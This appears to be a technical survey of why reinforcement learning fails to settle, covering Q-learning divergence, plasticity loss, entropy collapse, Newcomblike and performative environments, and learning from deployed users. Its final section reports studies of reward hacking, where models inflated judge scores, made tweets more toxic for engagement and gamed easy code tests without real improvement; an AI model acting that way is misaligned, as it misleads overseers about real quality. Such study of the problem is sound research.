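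Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, show that the switching can happen without bootstrapping or off-policy data. Their agent chooses between two paths of two steps each. The left path gives −1 and then 1, and the right path gives −1 and then 3, so the right path is better by 2. But the first state on each path shares a value with the second state on the other.

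When the agent goes left, it correctly learns 0 for the first state there and 1 for the second. The first state on the right therefore also gets 1, so the agent switches to the right. There it correctly learns 2 and 3, which gives the first state on the left a value of 3, so it switches back. The agent alternates forever, even though its values are exact for every state on its current path.

Reversing the rewards on the left path, to 1 and then −1, makes the agent settle on the left from any start, even though that is the worse policy. When it goes left, the right path appears to be worth −1, and when it goes right, the left path appears to be worth 3. So avoiding two parts of the triad doesn't ensure that the agent settles, or that it settles on a good policy.

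The greedy policies of deep networks also change often during training, but *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) suggests that this mechanism is probably not the reason, because the networks in its experiments should have enough capacity to represent any value function reasonably well.

### What the bounded-set results prove

Sean Meyn proved in 2024 that the weights in linear Q-learning stay bounded if the agent collects its data in a suitable way. Until then, researchers widely believed that the weights could grow without limit unless the method was modified. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) showed how quickly the weights approach a bounded set.

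In their version, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise uses a softmax over its Q-values. When the weights are large, it divides the Q-values by the weights' overall size before computing the softmax, so doubling every weight leaves the action probabilities unchanged. The theorem requires a small ε and a softmax that strongly favours the highest Q-value. The agent then mostly follows the greedy policy that Q-learning evaluates, so its data are close to on-policy. With a learning rate proportional to 1/(t + t₀), where t counts updates and t₀ is a constant, they prove that from some time on

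average of ‖wₜ‖² ≤ B₁ × ‖w₀‖² / (t + t₀)^c + B₂

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, and B₁, B₂ and c are positive constants. The first term, the influence of the starting weights, goes to zero, but B₂ doesn't. When the Q-values are stored in a table, the same technique bounds their distance from the true Q-values by terms that all go to zero. In ten runs of the linear method on a seven-state version of Baird's example, the weights stayed bounded over all 1,500 steps.

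The bound on average size doesn't by itself describe individual runs. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by the same three researchers, proves that the weights also approach a bounded set with probability one, and again gives a rate. The researchers think this is usually the best one can hope for without strong assumptions about the problem.

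Neither result guarantees that the weights stop moving inside the set, so chattering remains possible. Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, construct an example where the process has two equilibria even though some choice of weights gives exactly the true Q-values. In ten simulated runs from the same start, nine went to one equilibrium and the tenth to the other. Mehta and Meyn also show that if the policy that collects the data never changes, even a problem with one weight may have no equilibrium, or several.

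The quality of the final policy is also an open question. Liu, Xie and Zhang cite a proof that finding an optimal policy is NP-hard even when the features can represent the true Q-values exactly, so an efficient method that is guaranteed to find one in general is unlikely. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) reports a provably stable variant that uses a target network and caps the estimates, but its accuracy guarantee, too, holds only up to the approximation error.

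### Losing the ability to learn

A neural network can also fail by becoming unable to learn after long training, even when its outputs aren't growing and its policy isn't cycling. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates it with a simulated ant-like robot that earns reward for moving forward efficiently. The robot was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how far each update moves the policy.

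In one test, the floor's friction stayed the same for 50 million steps. The average result over 30 runs rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode. Although the environment's rules never changed, the agent's data changed with its behaviour. When the researchers instead changed the friction every 2 million steps, PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse.

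Most of the network's units had gone dormant, and its weights had grown steadily. In many networks, a unit whose output is always zero gets no gradient, so training can't revive it. Penalizing large weights reduced the damage but made the weights so small that the agent couldn't commit to good behaviour. The best results came from adding continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random weights at each step.

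Dohare and colleagues found the same decline in image recognition. They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each to tell two kinds of object apart. Accuracy reached up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th the networks did little better than a linear model, or worse. The standard training techniques Adam, dropout and normalisation made the decline worse. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Abbas, Zhao and colleagues had already found that deep agents lose the ability to learn good policies as they cycle through Atari games.

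It was unclear whether larger models would have this problem. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary) on eight languages in rotation. At intervals, they measured how quickly a copy of each model learned Vietnamese. All the models eventually got worse at this, though the effect was relatively small. With ten times as many parameters, the decline took about 6.7 times as long to begin. Their fitted formula predicts that a model with a billion parameters would begin to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens (word fragments).

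Three smaller models also declined when the eight languages were mixed throughout, so the decline doesn't require abrupt changes in the data. But these models learned to predict text without any reward, so the formula may not apply to reinforcement learning. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured dormant units, weight growth and other suspected causes, and none tracked the decline in every model.

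### Language models that lose their variety

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the model is the policy and each token it writes is an action. A common method, GRPO, samples several answers to a question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. This can make outputs much less varied.

Researchers track this with entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over possible tokens. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models with lower entropy give less diverse answers and that severe entropy collapse is associated with poorly calibrated confidence.

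Low entropy is expected when a policy has found the best answer, but it is a failure when the model stops sampling answers that might be better, like the bandit player that settles on the wrong action. One check is pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that always gives the same answer and is right on 60% of questions scores 60% for every k, while a model with a 50% chance on each question scores 50% with one try and about 99.9% with ten. *LaDi-RL* (2026) reports that standard GRPO shows this kind of diversity loss at large k.

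There is still no agreed explanation for the collapse. *Back to Basics* (2026) attributes it to GRPO reinforcing the answers in which the model is already most confident. *UloRL* (2025) attributes it to continued training on tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with high probability. With those tokens left out of the updates, entropy rose in all three models tested, whereas it had fallen with ordinary training. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists several other proposed causes, including the way PPO limits its updates, and adds one of its own, accumulating variance.

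The remedies have drawbacks. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) compared three of them and found that all reduced the collapse to some degree. The most flexible adds an entropy bonus only when needed to keep entropy near a target, but developers have to choose the target carefully. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* notes that entropy bonuses and penalties for moving away from a reference policy can destabilise training or limit how far reward rises.

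High entropy doesn't prove that a model's variety is useful either. *RAGEN-2* (2026) distinguishes how varied a model's reasoning is on one prompt from how much that reasoning depends on the prompt. A model that picks at random from the same four responses for every prompt has 2 bits of entropy on each one, even though its reasoning doesn't depend on the prompt at all.

### When the generator and the trainer disagree

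Developers often use one program to generate a model's answers and another to update its weights. Both should run the same policy, but differences in hardware or numerical precision can make them assign different probabilities to the same token. The data are then slightly off-policy, even if both programs use identical weights.

*LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, traces many collapses to a few tokens in an answer, or even one. Such a token might have a probability above 0.4 in the generator but only 0.01 in the trainer, while the typical difference for other tokens is about 0.001. The generator therefore produces it at least 40 times as often as the trainer's policy would. The token also gets a strong update, because the gradient on a token's own score in a softmax policy is proportional to one minus its probability. That factor is 0.99 here, compared with less than 0.6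 if the trainer gave the token the same probability as the generator.

In these runs, entropy exploded instead of collapsing, and larger mismatches coincided with larger gradients. Some corrections delayed the explosion by only a few training steps. The developers then used strict filters to keep the faulty data out of training.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch changes as training proceeds, so more precise arithmetic alone may not be enough. It proposes halving the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a preset minimum. This makes each faulty update smaller but also slows all other learning, so a model that appears to have settled may just be taking very small steps.

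## What happens when the environment responds to the policy itself?

When the environment responds to an agent's policy, the agent can settle on a poor policy or fail to settle at all. This can happen even with an exact table of Q-values, which avoids the instability that function approximation can cause in a fixed environment. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers can't tell which style it is using, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day. The data would presumably favour careful driving, because it prevents accidents and adds little to journey times. But if many such cars always drive carefully, other drivers learn that these cars yield, and they cut in. Journeys then take much longer than the experiment suggested,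 and some of the safety benefit disappears.

The experiment measured the average reward for a careful action under a policy that mixes both styles, which differs from the average reward for that action under a policy that is always careful. Bell and colleagues call this kind of environment a Newcomblike decision process. It is like an MDP, except that the probabilities of each next state and reward also depend on the agent's whole policy. The true Q-values therefore change as learning changes the policy.

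Unlike players in most game theory, the other drivers in this model don't have to respond rationally. Bell and colleagues think this suits traffic, since most people probably don't reason well about rare, severe events such as crashes. They also expect most real problems to be only partly Newcomblike, because most of what a car meets on the road responds to its actions rather than its reputation.

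### Newcomb's problem as a learning task

The name comes from a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take only an opaque box (one-boxing) or both that box and a transparent one containing some money (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts a much larger sum in the opaque box if it expects the agent to one-box, and leaves it empty otherwise.

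In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not the action it will draw from it. Let p be the probability that the agent one-boxes. The opaque box contains 10 with probability p, and the transparent box always contains 5, so the average rewards are

one-boxing: 10p  two-boxing: 5 + 10p

Two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing at every value of p, the probability that the agent one-boxes. But the policy's average payoff is p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p, which rises from 5 for an agent that always two-boxes to 10 for one that always one-boxes.

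Suppose a Q-learner one-boxes 95% of the time and two-boxes the other 5% to explore. One-boxing earns 9.5 on average and two-boxing 14.5, so the agent soon switches. Now p is 0.05, one-boxing earns 0.5 and two-boxing 5.5, and the agent has no reason to switch back. As exploration fades, its reward falls to 5 a round. Its Q-values are accurate for the policy it follows, but they don't include the policy's effect on the boxes.

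An agent that never explores can do better. If it happens to one-box from the start, it receives 10 every time and never finds out that two-boxing would have given it 15. In an ordinary bandit, the same lack of exploration could keep an agent on the worse action.

The outcome also depends on what the predictor responds to. If it predicts each action with a fixed accuracy, the odds for each action never change, so the problem is an ordinary bandit. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) simulates a case like this, where an underwater robot decides whether to repair a leak. Repairing costs 2,000 if the prediction is right and 4,000 if it is wrong. Not repairing costs 3,000 if the prediction is right and 1,000 if it is wrong. Not repairing is 1,000 cheaper whichever action was predicted, so it corresponds to two-boxing.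 But repairing costs less on average if the prediction is right more than 75% of the time. Over 10,000 rounds, an agent using SARSA learned to repair when the accuracy was very high and not to repair when it was very low. Near 75% it chose at random. So the same kind of learner can end up one-boxing when the predictor responds to its action and two-boxing when the predictor responds to its policy.

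### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues use ratifiability, a concept from philosophical decision theory, to describe the policies a value-based learner can end up with. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest true Q-value, given that the agent follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, always two-boxing is ratifiable, because an agent with that policy earns 5 and would earn 0 if it one-boxed instead. Always one-boxing isn't ratifiable, because the agent could raise its payoff from 10 to 15 by two-boxing.

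The main theorem of Bell and colleagues concerns agents that meet two conditions. The agent must, with probability approaching one, take an action whose Q-value is at or very near the highest, and if its policy converges, its Q-values must converge to the true values under that policy. Such an agent can converge only to a policy that is ratifiable in every state it visits infinitely often. If it approached any other policy, some other action would eventually have a higher Q-value, and the agent would move away. Tabular Q-learning and SARSA meet the second condition if the agent keeps exploring, the learning rates are suitable, and the environment is continuous, meaning that small changes in the policy cause only small changes in the odds of each outcome.

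An agent that explores only finitely often has to satisfy a weaker condition, that the actions it keeps taking are equally good under its policy. Every deterministic policy satisfies this condition, including always one-boxing, but some optimal policies don't. Suppose the first of two actions always gives 1 more reward than the second, while both rewards fall by 100 × (p − ½)², where p is now the probability of the first action. The best policy takes the first action 50.5% of the time. A learner with accurate Q-values can't stay at this policy, because the first action has the higher Q-value and the learner would take it more often.

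Every continuous Newcomblike decision process has at least one ratifiable policy, which is, roughly, a policy that is among the best responses to the environment it creates. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Continuity is often plausible, since observers who estimate an agent's habits from a sample of its actions respond gradually as those habits change.

An environment may also have several ratifiable policies. Suppose the agent plays against an opponent who draws actions from the agent's own policy. Each player gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Three policies are ratifiable: always choosing a, which earns 2; always choosing b, which earns 1; and choosing a one third of the time, which earns 2/3 on average. The theorem rules out convergence to any other policy, but it doesn't determine which of the three a learner will reach, or whether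 it will reach any.

### When the policy cannot settle

In another thought experiment, Death in Damascus, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already chosen a city, using a prediction of the agent's policy, and the agent survives only in the other one. If survival is worth 10 and the agent stays with probability q, then staying earns 10(1 − q) on average and fleeing earns 10q. These are equal only at q = ½, so that is the only ratifiable policy. It also has the highest expected payoff, 5.

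An agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value, apart from exploration that fades to zero, can't converge to even odds because it always puts nearly all its probability on one city. Since it can't converge to any other policy either, its policy never converges. It also does badly along the way, earning about 0.2 a round when it puts 99% of its probability on one city.

Softmax agents, which make each action's probability proportional to e^(Q/temperature), can maintain intermediate probabilities. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is then to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. They set the temperature after n rounds to n^(−α) and did at least 20,000 runs for each value of α. They counted a run as successful if the agent valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more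 after 5,000 rounds. This threshold distinguishes the mixed policy, under which going to Aleppo yields about 6.67 on average, from always going to Aleppo, which yields 5. The agents converged reliably if the temperature fell slowly enough.

Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem, which has three actions with average rewards

reward of action i = π(i + 1) + B × π(i)

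where the action after the third is the first. B is zero unless all three probabilities are at least ¼, in which case it is 4 × 13³ × (π(1) − ¼) × (π(2) − ¼) × (π(3) − ¼). The only ratifiable policy is to play all three equally often, where B is about 5.1. If one action becomes slightly more likely than the others, its reward rises by about five times as much as its probability, so the agent plays it still more. Once the policy has moved far enough from even odds, B is zero and the best action is the one before the most common action, so the agent can't stay there either. They prove that the policy of a softmax agent that keeps exploring while its temperature falls to zero almost surely never converges, provided it uses the same learning rate for every action.

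They have only a conjecture for a simpler game, loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. The opponent plays each action with the same probability as the agent. A win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The only ratifiable policy is to play all three actions equally often, which earns an average of (1 − 10)/3 = −3 a round. No policy has a lower average, and always playing rock would earn 0 because every round would be a draw. So if a value-based learner that kept exploring did converge here, it would converge to the worst policy.

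Bell and colleagues believe that slowly cooling softmax agents don't converge in this game, and five simulated runs support this. They also ran five agents that explored 1% of the time and otherwise took the action with the highest average reward so far. When such an agent mostly plays rock, paper earns more, so it switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each phase lasted longer than the one before, so the action frequencies kept swinging too. Again, they have no proof that the frequencies never converge.

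They prove results about frequencies only for one-state problems and for agents that become nearly deterministic. If several actions each keep a positive share of the rounds in the limit, the agent must earn the same reward from always playing any one of them. For each of these actions, some other action must also look at least as good while the agent is playing it, since otherwise the agent could keep playing it forever. Equal shares in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors meet both conditions, so the conditions don't determine whether the frequencies converge in that game.

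### Retrain, redeploy, repeat

Developers often train a new version of a system on data from the current one, deploy it, and retrain once they have more data. In 2023, Debmalya Mandal, Stelios Triantafyllou and Goran Radanovic introduced performative reinforcement learning, a framework for this process. Deploying a policy π produces an MDP, M(π), whose transition probabilities and rewards depend on π. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) gives recommender systems and chatbots as examples, because their policies influence what users want and therefore how users behave. In repeated retraining, the developer finds the best policy for M(π) as if that MDP were fixed, deploys it, and starts again with the resulting MDP.

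One number can stand in for the policy. Suppose a self-driving car keeps x metres behind the vehicle ahead, and the best distance in the traffic that results is

x′ = ax + b

If a is negative, longer distances tempt more drivers to cut in, so retraining chooses a shorter one. The distance x = b/(1 − a) reproduces itself, and each round of retraining multiplies the deviation from it by a. In all the cases below, that distance is 40 metres:

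| a | b | Distances after successive rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 60 | 20, 50, 35, 42.5, 38.75 | Converges to 40 |
| −1 | 80 | 20, 60, 20, 60, 20 | Alternates forever |
| −1.5 | 100 | 38, 43, 35.5, 46.75, 29.9 | Swings more and more widely |
| 1.5 | −20 | 42, 43, 44.5, 46.75, 50.1 | Moves away in one direction |

So retraining converges when a is between −1 and 1. Moving only halfway to the new distance each time would make the third case converge, because each step would multiply the deviation by −0.25. The fourth case would still diverge, because each step would multiply the deviation by 1.25. A real policy consists of probabilities, so it can't move away without limit, but it can jump between extremes or get stuck at one of them.

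The convergence theorems for repeated retraining assume that the environment's transition probabilities and rewards change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the policy. This assumption alone doesn't guarantee convergence, because when two actions are almost equally good, a tiny change in the environment can change which one is best. The theorems therefore also assume a regulariser, a term that penalises extreme policies and makes the best response change gradually.

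In Death in Damascus, plain retraining alternates forever between "always stay" and "always flee". With an entropy bonus of strength λ, the best response to a policy that stays with probability q is to stay with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(10 − 20q)/λ)). Near q = ½ this behaves like the linear rule with a = −5/λ, so retraining converges if λ is above 5. With λ = 10 and a start at 0.9, the probability of staying goes to 0.31, 0.59, 0.45 and 0.52. With λ = 2 and the same start, it goes to 0.02, 0.99 and 0.01, and never settles.

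Pollatos and colleagues extend repeated retraining to data that an adversary has partly corrupted. They prove that the last iterate still converges to an approximately stable policy, with an error proportional to the square root of the corrupted share. Reducing that share a hundredfold therefore reduces the error only tenfold.

### Stable policies and optimal ones

Let J(π′; π) be the expected return of running policy π′ in the environment that deploying π produces. A policy π is performatively stable if no other policy earns a higher return in the environment π produces, so that J(π′; π) ≤ J(π; π) for every π′. It is performatively optimal if no other policy earns a higher return when each is evaluated in the environment its own deployment produces, so that J(π′; π′) ≤ J(π; π) for every π′.

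If the boxes in Newcomb's problem are filled for an agent that one-boxes with probability p, an agent that one-boxes with probability p′ earns 10p + 5(1 − p′) on average. With p fixed, the best p′ is zero, so retraining reaches "always two-box" in one round and stays there, earning 5. This policy is stable but not optimal, since "always one-box" earns 10. Stability is close to ratifiability here. A policy that is ratifiable in every state is also performatively stable, because in a fixed MDP any policy that can be improved has a better action available in some state.

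An ordinary policy-gradient method such as REINFORCE doesn't find the optimal policy either. It leaves the environment's probabilities out of the gradient, but here they depend on the policy. In Newcomb's problem, the method would compute the benefit of raising p as 10p − (5 + 10p) = −5, when the expected reward rises by 5 for each unit of p. It would therefore lower p from any value between 0 and 1, when it should raise it.

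Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, account for the missing term by measuring the policy's effect directly. Their algorithm deploys pairs of policies shifted slightly in opposite directions from the current one, and evaluates each in the environment it produces. At p = 0.5 in Newcomb's problem, deploying p = 0.51 and p = 0.49 would give 7.55 and 7.45. Dividing the difference of 0.1 by 0.02 gives the correct slope of 5. After averaging over many random directions, the algorithm moves part of the way towards the policy indicated by the estimated slopes, while keeping every action's probability above a minimum.

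An algorithm that improves a policy in small steps can stop at one that is better only than its neighbours. Chen and Huang prove that this doesn't happen if the entropy bonus is strong enough relative to how sharply the environment responds. They also assume that the environment responds smoothly and that every policy visits every state often enough. If the transition probabilities respond too strongly, no bonus is large enough for the proof to work. When these conditions hold, the number of evaluations grows roughly with the fourth power of the accuracy, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. Each evaluation tests a new policy in the environment as it responds to that policy, which could be slow and expensive with real traffic or users. Chen and Huang compared their algorithm with repeated retraining in a simulated environment, where it earned more reward whether or not the bonus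 was counted.

The guarantee applies to reward plus the entropy bonus, and the bonus shifts the optimum here as it does in an ordinary bandit. In Newcomb's problem with λ = 1, the policy one-boxes 99.3% of the time and earns 9.97. With λ = 10, it one-boxes 62% of the time and earns 8.1.

### Mixtures of policies

Without an assumption about how the environment responds to the policy, a stable policy may not exist. Suppose an agent wants to avoid Death and can either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death goes to Damascus if the agent's probability of staying is at least 0.5, and to Aleppo otherwise. An agent that stays with probability 0.5 or more would do better to flee, and an agent that stays with a lower probability would do better to stay.

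A mixture of policies can solve this problem. Before each episode, the agent picks a policy at random from a collection, and the environment responds to that policy. Suppose the agent stays with probability 0.51 in half of the episodes and 0.49 in the other half. Under either policy, it survives 49% of the time and earns 4.9 on average. If Death's choices were held fixed, always staying would earn 0 in half of the episodes and 10 in the other half, for an average of 5. Always fleeing would also average 5. Switching to a fixed policy would therefore gain the agent at most 0.1 on average, or 0.01 if the probabilities were 0.501 and 0.499.

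In performative prediction, a model makes predictions instead of acting over several steps. Gabriele Farina and Juan Carlos Perdomo showed in 2026 that mixtures achieve this kind of stability in that setting without any assumption about the response. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) asks whether the same is true when actions also affect later states. The answer depends on which alternative policies the mixture is compared with.

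A mixture is globally stable if no fixed policy π′ would earn more on average in the environments the mixture produces, meaning the average of J(π′; π) − J(π; π) over the mixture is not positive for any π′. Local stability replaces this difference with a first-order approximation. For each state, the approximation takes the gain from choosing an action there as π′ would and then following the deployed policy π. It weights this gain by how often π visits the state, even if π′ would visit it much more or less often.

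Mandal proves that a simple learning rule reaches local stability however the environment responds, even if it changes abruptly. After deploying a policy, the agent updates each action's probability in each state by

π(a | s) ← π(a | s) × exp( η × w(s) × Q(s, a) )

and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here w(s) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s. The final mixture gives equal weight to all T policies deployed so far. With S states, A actions per state and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest local gain that remains is at most

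(1/(1 − γ)²) × √( S ln A / 2T )

With ten states, two actions and γ = 0.9, this bound takes about 35,000 deployments to fall to 1, on a scale where returns range from 0 to 10. The guarantee applies to the collection of past policies, so the latest policy may keep changing. To benefit from the guarantee, a developer would have to keep drawing from the old policies instead of deploying the latest one.

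Global stability can be impossible even for mixtures. Mandal shows this with an example called the survival chain, which he generated with the AI model Fable 5. An agent receives reward only if it survives H stages in a row. At each stage it chooses between two actions. In one version of the environment, the first action is always safe and the second fails with probability 2ε. In the other version, the two are reversed. Once a policy is deployed, the environment takes whichever version gives that policy the lower chance of survival.

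With ten stages and ε = 0.1, the agent's best defence is to choose each action half the time, which gives it a 90% chance of passing each stage and a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% chance of surviving all ten. A policy that always chooses the same action survives for certain in one version, where that action is safe at every stage, and with probability 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% in the other. In either version, the survival rates of "always first" and "always second" average about 55%. So whatever mixture the agent deploys, at least one of these two policies would have survived at least 55% of the time in the same environments, compared with at most 35% for the mixture.

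Local stability misses this because it considers a change at only one stage at a time. Suppose a mixture contains two policies, one that chooses the first action slightly more than half the time and one that chooses it slightly less. The environment responds to each policy with a different version, so at any one stage both actions are safe about equally often, and changing the choice at that stage gains almost nothing. Changing the choices at all ten stages together does help, because the same action is safe throughout an episode. With only one stage, "always first" and "always second" average 90%, the same as the mixed policy, so the two kinds of stability coincide.

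To approach global stability, Mandal assumes that all the transition probabilities the environment can produce lie within a distance ε_P of a common reference. They may change abruptly within that range, and the rewards may respond in any way. A version of the learning rule without the weights w(s) then reduces the global gain to at most γε_P/(1 − γ)³, plus a term that goes to zero. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.001, this bound is 0.9, on a scale where returns can't exceed 10. The bound exceeds 10, and so is uninformative, once ε_P passes about 0.011.

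He says a remaining gain proportional to ε_P is unavoidable, but his proof covers only learners that see a limited number of episodes. For learners with unlimited data, the survival chain still rules out exact global stability, but the gain it forces is proportional to ε_P², which is much smaller than ε_P when ε_P is small. Nobody has shown whether one learning rule can achieve both the local and the global guarantee. With several learners, the two kinds of stability can differ even in a fixed game.

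### Learning the value of whole policies

The learner in Newcomb's problem went wrong because it assigned values to actions, but it could assign them to policies instead. Suppose it treats the eleven policies p = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 as the arms of a bandit, picks one each round, and records the reward. The arms' average rewards are 5, 5.5, 6 and so on up to 10, regardless of how often the learner picks each arm. The problem is again an ordinary bandit, so any method that converges on ordinary bandits will find that always one-boxing is best. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners of this kind converge to the best of the policies they consider.

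The main difficulty is the number of policies. With ten states and the same eleven probabilities to choose from in each, there are 11¹⁰ policies, or about 26 billion. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict a policy's return from a description of the policy, which could let an agent generalise from the policies it has tried. Bell and colleagues note that this work was on ordinary environments and that it is not yet clear how practical the approach is. The method also assumes that the predictor responds to the policy picked for the round. If the predictor responded instead to the procedure that picks the policies, the same problem would arise for that procedure.

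A designer can also change how the agent is rewarded. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an overseer who scores the agent's choice. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and the boxes hold $1,000 and $1,000,000. If the overseer sees only the action and scores it by the expected payout given that action, one-boxing scores 900,000 and two-boxing 101,000, so any agent that maximises its score will one-box. If the overseer sees the money itself, the choice depends on how the agent reasons about prediction and cause. Oesterheld assumes that the agent already has a model of its situation, so the analysis doesn't show what a learner would converge to.

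### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed since 2020, also evaluates whole policies and adds a way to handle environments that the agent can't model exactly. Unlike a Bayesian agent, an infra-Bayesian agent can leave some possibilities without probabilities and choose the policy with the best worst case among them. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built what they describe as the first working implementation, for problems with a single state.

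Each hypothesis in their agent scores a reward function f as

λ × (average of f under a probability distribution) + b

and the agent values a policy by its lowest score across the set of hypotheses. When an observation rules out some possible outcomes, the agent adds the value they would have contributed to b instead of discarding it, which keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan. With only one hypothesis in the set, the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one, as Aryal and colleagues confirmed in four bandits.

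In this version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. The infra-Bayesian agent compares a range of policies and chooses the best one whatever the predictor's accuracy, one-boxing when the accuracy is above 55% and two-boxing when it is below. But the agent is given all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it has nothing to learn. It succeeds because it includes the predictor's response when it calculates the value of each policy, and an ordinary planner that did the same would make the same choice. The result doesn't show that an infra-Bayesian agent can learn to one-box from experience, which the Q-learner fails to do.

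A second experiment tests the worst-case rule. One arm of a bandit pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change every round, and an adversary may choose them. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 a round. It has a better worst case than the Bayesian agents it was compared with, but each of those agents was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that considered all combinations equally likely would also pull the second arm.

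The agent does learn in a third experiment. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. In risky worlds, the better arm also has some chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agent starts with a probability for it.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
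|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. When almost all the worlds were safe, its caution led to a regret of 39.6. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4 on average, so this regret is equivalent to about 99 such pulls, compared with one for the Bayesian agent.

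None of the learning experiments used an environment that responds to the agent's policy. Aryal and colleagues also report that their agent's regret bounds still grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the bounds don't guarantee that its average regret per round goes to zero.

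## What happens when the reward comes from the users of a deployed system?

A company that runs a chatbot or a coding assistant can see when users click a thumbs-up, complain, or delete the code they have just received. The developer can turn these reactions into rewards and update the model's weights, which changes the system for every later user. A reaction can also change the system's behavior while the weights stay fixed, by becoming part of the text the model reads before its next answer.

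Suppose a user tells a travel assistant that its answers are too long. If its weights are fixed, the assistant will probably shorten its answers for the rest of that conversation and return to long ones in the next. If the developer trains it on thousands of such complaints, answers get shorter for everyone, including people who liked the long ones. Either kind of adjustment can produce reward hacking, earning a high measured reward in a way the designer did not intend.

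### Feedback that changes only the text

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found reward hacking in models whose weights never changed. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, scored a college application essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, then rewrote the essay as author. The researchers ran five rounds of this on each of 23 essays and paid human raters to score the results by the same rubric.

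The judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge then scored the rewritten essays much higher than the humans did, and the human scores fell in the last round. Another copy of the judge, which saw each essay on its own, gave scores close to the human ratings, so the inflation depended on the conversation history. The gap was wider when author and judge both saw the last three rounds than when both saw only one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant. With GPT-4 the gap was smaller, and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

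The judge in this experiment stands in for a user, and real users may react differently. Pan and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Alexander Pan and others, also with simulated people, in which a model that kept revising tweets to get more engagement made the tweets more toxic. In coding, the feedback can come from running the program. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues report in *SpecBench* (2026) that when agents repeatedly revised code, 73.8% of the optimisations for graphics processors and 46.8% of those for algorithm design improved the score on an easy-to-run test without improving the real task.

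A developer can undo this kind of hacking by starting a new conversation, unless the product carries notes from one conversation to the next. If the weights have changed, the developer has to retrain the model or restore an older version.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor sells a code editor with its own coding model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how the company trains Composer on its users' reactions. Coding models usually learn in simulated environments, but it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Training with real users removes the error that comes from simulating them.

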